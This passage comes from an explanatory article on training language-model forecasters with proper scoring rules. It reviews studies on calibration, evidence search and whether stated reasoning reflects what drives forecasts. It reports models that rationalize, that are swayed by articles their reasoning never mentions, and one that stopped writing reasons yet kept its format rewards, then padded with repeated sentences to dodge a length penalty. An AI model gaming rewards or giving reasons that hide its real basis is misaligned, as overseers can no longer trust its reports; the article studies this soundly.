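With the hints removed, training made the model more accurate and better calibrated. The trained model, OpenForecaster, has 8 billion parameters and was competitive with much larger models on questions about events from May to August 2025. Its long-term forecasts also became more consistent. Consistency tests check, for example, whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Greater consistency is mildly encouraging because Arcuschin and colleagues looked for rationalization by checking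 for contradictory answers to reversed questions. But a model can give consistent numbers without using its stated reasons.

### Learning to search for evidence

*AlphaBet* trains a model to find its own evidence and make forecasts. The model can search for news articles, read them and run calculations before giving a probability for each possible outcome. It forecasts each event at several earlier dates, seeing only articles available by each date, and every forecast receives a separate reward, the negative Brier score. The training set contained 1,028 Polymarket events and 3,965 combinations of event and date. All of the events took place after the release of the original model, GLM-4.5-Air, so it could not have memorized the outcomes. This is safer than telling a model to ignore outcomes it already knows.

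On 230 events from March to May 2026, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5% and the Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. These Brier scores are higher than those of the other systems because they sum the squared errors for every possible outcome, on a scale from 0 to 2. A forecast that gave every outcome the same probability scored 0.771. On FutureX, a separate set of forecasting questions from the same months, accuracy rose from 51.3% to 57.9% and the Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.528.

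The researchers also varied which version of the model gathered the evidence and which used it to make the forecast. Training had improved both steps. This is stronger evidence of a better forecasting process than a lower Brier score alone, since a model can't find more useful articles just by adjusting its final probabilities.

*AlphaBet* also shows how a training program can undermine a proper scoring rule. Many programs subtract the group's average reward and divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so that every group has a similar spread. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70% and a model's forecasts vary slightly around 70%. Raising a forecast by one point improves its reward by about 0.006 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.014 if it does not. The division makes these two changes about equal, so the cases where the event does not happen count for too little.

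*AlphaBet* gives a formula for the probability that such training actually favours. If q_k is the true chance of outcome k and σ_k is the standard deviation of the rewards when k happens, then, leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero,

favoured probability of k = (q_k / σ_k) / Σ (q_j / σ_j),

where the sum covers all possible outcomes. In the example, the two standard deviations are in the ratio 0.6 to 1.4, so the favoured probability is

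(0.7 / 0.6) / (0.7 / 0.6 + 0.3 / 1.4) ≈ 0.84.

As the forecasts rise towards 84%, the imbalance grows and the favoured probability rises further. With two outcomes, the division therefore encourages overconfidence much as ranking does. With more outcomes, it can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes. In the *AlphaBet* experiments, dividing made Brier scores worse but hardly changed how often the model's most likely outcome was correct. *AlphaBet*, *Future-as-Label* and OpenForecaster all subtract the average without dividing.

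### A warning without an experiment

None of these results shows that outcome rewards taught a model to rationalize. Xu and colleagues warn that training on outcomes can favour reasons that explain what happened over beliefs that the evidence supported at the time. They cite no source for this, and a few sentences later they call the problem a "possible leakage pathway". If the model can't see the outcome, this could happen only if training reinforced forecasts that were right by luck.

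One suggested remedy is to reward forecasts for being close to how often the event followed similar situations. If similar meetings end in a rate cut 55% of the time, a forecast of p would earn −(p − 0.55)² whatever the outcome of this meeting. On average, the ordinary Brier reward differs from this only by a constant, so the change would reduce noise without altering which forecast is best. But someone has to decide which meetings are similar, and an average over a few meetings would also be noisy.

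Lee and colleagues raise a related concern that forecasting models can earn reward too easily without proper reasoning. They suggest extra rewards for consistent reasoning or for answering related questions. But a judge of consistency might reward text that merely sounds coherent. Related questions seem safer if they have their own outcomes, because one explanation would then have to fit several independent facts.

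### How much reasoning changes the forecast

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested the reasoning of two Eternis-Forecaster models, which were trained to forecast with reinforcement learning. They gave the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, an empty reasoning section so that it would answer immediately. Its immediate answer matched its most common answer after reasoning on 67% of 302 test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two other sets.

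Reasoning raised accuracy on the main set by only 1.9 percentage points. The model's stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90). When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

A 67% match is high, because a model's answers vary even when it reasons every time. When the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, reasoned about the same question ten times, it gave its most common answer less than two thirds of the time on average. Some of the larger model's mismatches may therefore be ordinary variation rather than an effect of reasoning.

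However, reasoning may add little simply because the questions depend mostly on information. The smaller model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news articles in the prompt mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% when they did not. Reasoning cannot produce a name that is in neither the articles nor the model's memory. As in the multiplication example, a match also does not rule out that the model used its written reasoning.

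Sarfati and colleagues next removed news articles one at a time from the smaller model's prompts. They compared its average stated probability over three responses before and after each removal. Of 1,303 removals, 460 changed the average by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally did between responses to the same prompt. The articles removed in these cases seem to have influenced the forecast without visibly affecting the reasoning.

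Chance could explain some of these changes. If single forecasts had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, about 35% of the averages would change by more than 5 points even if the articles had no influence, and the observed share was also 35% (460 out of 1,303). The comparison of the texts also relied on shared words and character sequences, so it could have missed a small but important change, such as calling a piece of evidence weak instead of strong.

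The model cited the evidence it relied on much more often when the researchers had added that evidence. They inserted a misleading article into the prompts for 489 questions. The model followed the article and cited it on 81% of the questions, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

These experiments can't show what the forecasting reward did, because Sarfati and colleagues don't report the immediate-answer test or the removal test for a model without forecasting training. The developers made the smaller forecaster from Qwen3-8B. If Qwen3-8B responds to missing articles in the same way, the behavior came from its earlier training. Running both tests before and after forecasting training would show whether that training changed the behavior.

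### When the reasoning disappears

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) observed reasoning change during training. They gave Qwen3-8B descriptions of two machine-learning methods and asked which would perform better on a particular benchmark. They took the answers for 11,488 pairs from published results. The model gained 3 points for choosing the better method and lost 3 for choosing the worse one, and it received smaller rewards for using the right format.

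In the tests, a choice counted as correct only if the model made it again when the methods appeared in the opposite order, so random guessing would score 25%. These are the results, in per cent:

| Training | Written reasoning by the end | Main test | Recent methods in other fields | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | 25.3 | 12.6 | 20.1 |
| Imitating correct answers | None | 77.1 | 45.7 | 63.4 |
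| Outcome reward | Stopped during training | 72.7 | 46.0 | 65.9 |
| Example reasoning, then outcome reward (DAPO) | Coherent | 71.4 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| Example reasoning, then outcome reward (Dr. GRPO) | Superficial | 71.4 | 49.1 | 67.5 |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO are two reinforcement learning methods. The model in the third row, which was given no example reasoning, was also trained with DAPO. Partway through training, it stopped writing reasons but still earned the format rewards. When Mule and colleagues penalized responses shorter than 600 characters, it repeated three or four sentences before answering.

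The model trained with Dr. GRPO wrote less and less, and its reasons often became superficial. For example, it might choose a method because it was "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. Yet this model did best on both additional tests. The differences between the trained models are too small to show that superficial reasoning helps, but the model did not need coherent reasons to predict well.

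The remark about recency is a poor justification, but it may partly reflect what influenced the choice. Newer methods often perform better, and a model might recognize them from the techniques they use. Most of the trained models favoured newer methods on the easiest pairs.

The main test is not a pure test of forecasting, because its methods came from the same years as those in the training set, and Qwen3-8B might have read about some of the results. The test on other fields reduces this problem by using papers from 2024 onwards, but accuracy on that test was much lower.

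### A scoring rule for the reasoning

A proper scoring rule might improve reasoning by favouring reasons that lead to accurate probabilities. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on questions with known answers rather than on forecasts. After a model wrote its reasoning, they read the probability the model gave to each possible answer.

Ordinary outcome training draws one answer from the model's probabilities and rewards it if it is right. Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has 30%. A model that chooses them in those proportions is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while a model that always chooses the first is right 70% of the time. The reward therefore favours putting all the probability on the first answer. A Brier reward is highest on average when the model gives the answers probabilities of 70% and 30%.

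On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, models given ordinary outcome training were at least 99% confident in 60.6% to 68.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 0.3% to 1.2% after training with the Brier score. Across four small models, training with the Brier score also lowered the average Brier score by 0.068 to 0.080 on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, even after Gao and colleagues adjusted the confidence of both versions.

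The models achieved these gains mostly by learning to get better probabilities from the same kind of reasoning text, not by reasoning better. The main method did not reward the reasoning text and penalized the model for moving away from its original way of writing. Using reasoning from the untrained model during training produced indistinguishable results. Some of the improvement in forecasting systems could have the same source, since their Brier scores alone can't show whether a system found better reasons or made better use of the same ones.

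In a second stage, Gao and colleagues also rewarded the reasoning, using the Brier score of the probabilities that followed it. They detected no improvement over the first stage. This reward also did no better than rewarding the reasoning when a sampled answer was right, though they compared the two on only one small model. On exam questions, both rewards are highest when the model is certain of the right answer. In forecasting, the best possible answer may be 55%. A reward for right answers would still favour certainty in that case, but the Brier score would not, so the choice of reward could matter more for the reasoning.
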